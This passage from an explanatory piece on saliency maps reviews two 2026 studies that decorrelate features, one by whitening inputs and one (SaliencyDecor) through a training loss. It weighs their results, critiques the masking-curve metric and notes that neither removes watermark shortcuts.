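### Removing correlations between features

Suppression depends on correlated features, such as two pixels that brighten together. Some researchers have therefore tried to improve maps by decorrelating the features first.

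Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues applied this idea to the input in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026). Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They tested 16 saliency methods with five transformations, four of which fully whiten the data.

They also analysed a case with two variables mathematically. The first contains the class signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise, which has a correlation *c* with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

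$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and equal noise, the second variable has −0.8 times the weight of the first, although it contains no information about the class. Of the five transformations, only partial regression, which replaces each variable with the part that cannot be predicted from the other, reduced this weight to zero.

This success is smaller than it appears, because the prediction depends on the two original variables exactly as before. The suppression now happens before the classifier, when partial regression subtracts 0.8 times the second variable from the first. A map of the transformed variables therefore looks cleaner but does not show the suppression.

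In their main experiments, Clark and colleagues had networks distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped blocks in 8-by-8-pixel images with a background of smoothed noise. Three closely related whitening methods raised the average quality of the maps almost to the level for unsmoothed noise, whose pixels are uncorrelated. Partial regression, the only method that worked in the two-variable case, was among the two weakest. The benefit also varied between saliency methods and networks, and the researchers conclude that whitening does not fundamentally prevent maps from highlighting uninformative pixels.

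In *SaliencyDecor*, the decorrelation takes place inside the network during training. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, combined three losses:

$$L = L_{class} + \alpha\, L_{consistency} + \lambda\, L_{decorr}$$

The decorrelation loss penalises correlations between features that the network has already whitened in groups of 64. The consistency loss penalises any change in the prediction after masking the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients. The weights were α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

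| | Ordinary training | Consistency without decorrelation | Decorrelation alone | SaliencyDecor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.6% | 92.8% | 81.4% | 95.1% |
| Area under the masking curve on MNIST digits | 5,353 | 4,459 | Not reported | 3,707 |

Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points on four other benchmarks or network designs, and stayed at 99.4% on MNIST. Decorrelation alone performed poorly, so any benefit from it depends on combining it with the consistency loss.

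The masking curve shows how accuracy falls as the researchers remove pixels in order of importance. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall, which Karkehabadi and colleagues take as a sign that the map found the pixels that matter. But each curve comes from a different network, and a network that copes badly with missing pixels would lose accuracy quickly even with a poor map. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would distinguish the two explanations.

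Neither form of decorrelation removes the link between a shortcut and the label. Whitening makes features uncorrelated with one another, but a watermark that appears mostly on dogs still predicts "dog". A sharper map could concentrate more heat on the watermark, which would be useful if it happened only in networks that rely on the watermark. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test a known shortcut. Training the linked and balanced watermark networks with their method would show whether decorrelation makes the two kinds of map easier to tell apart.
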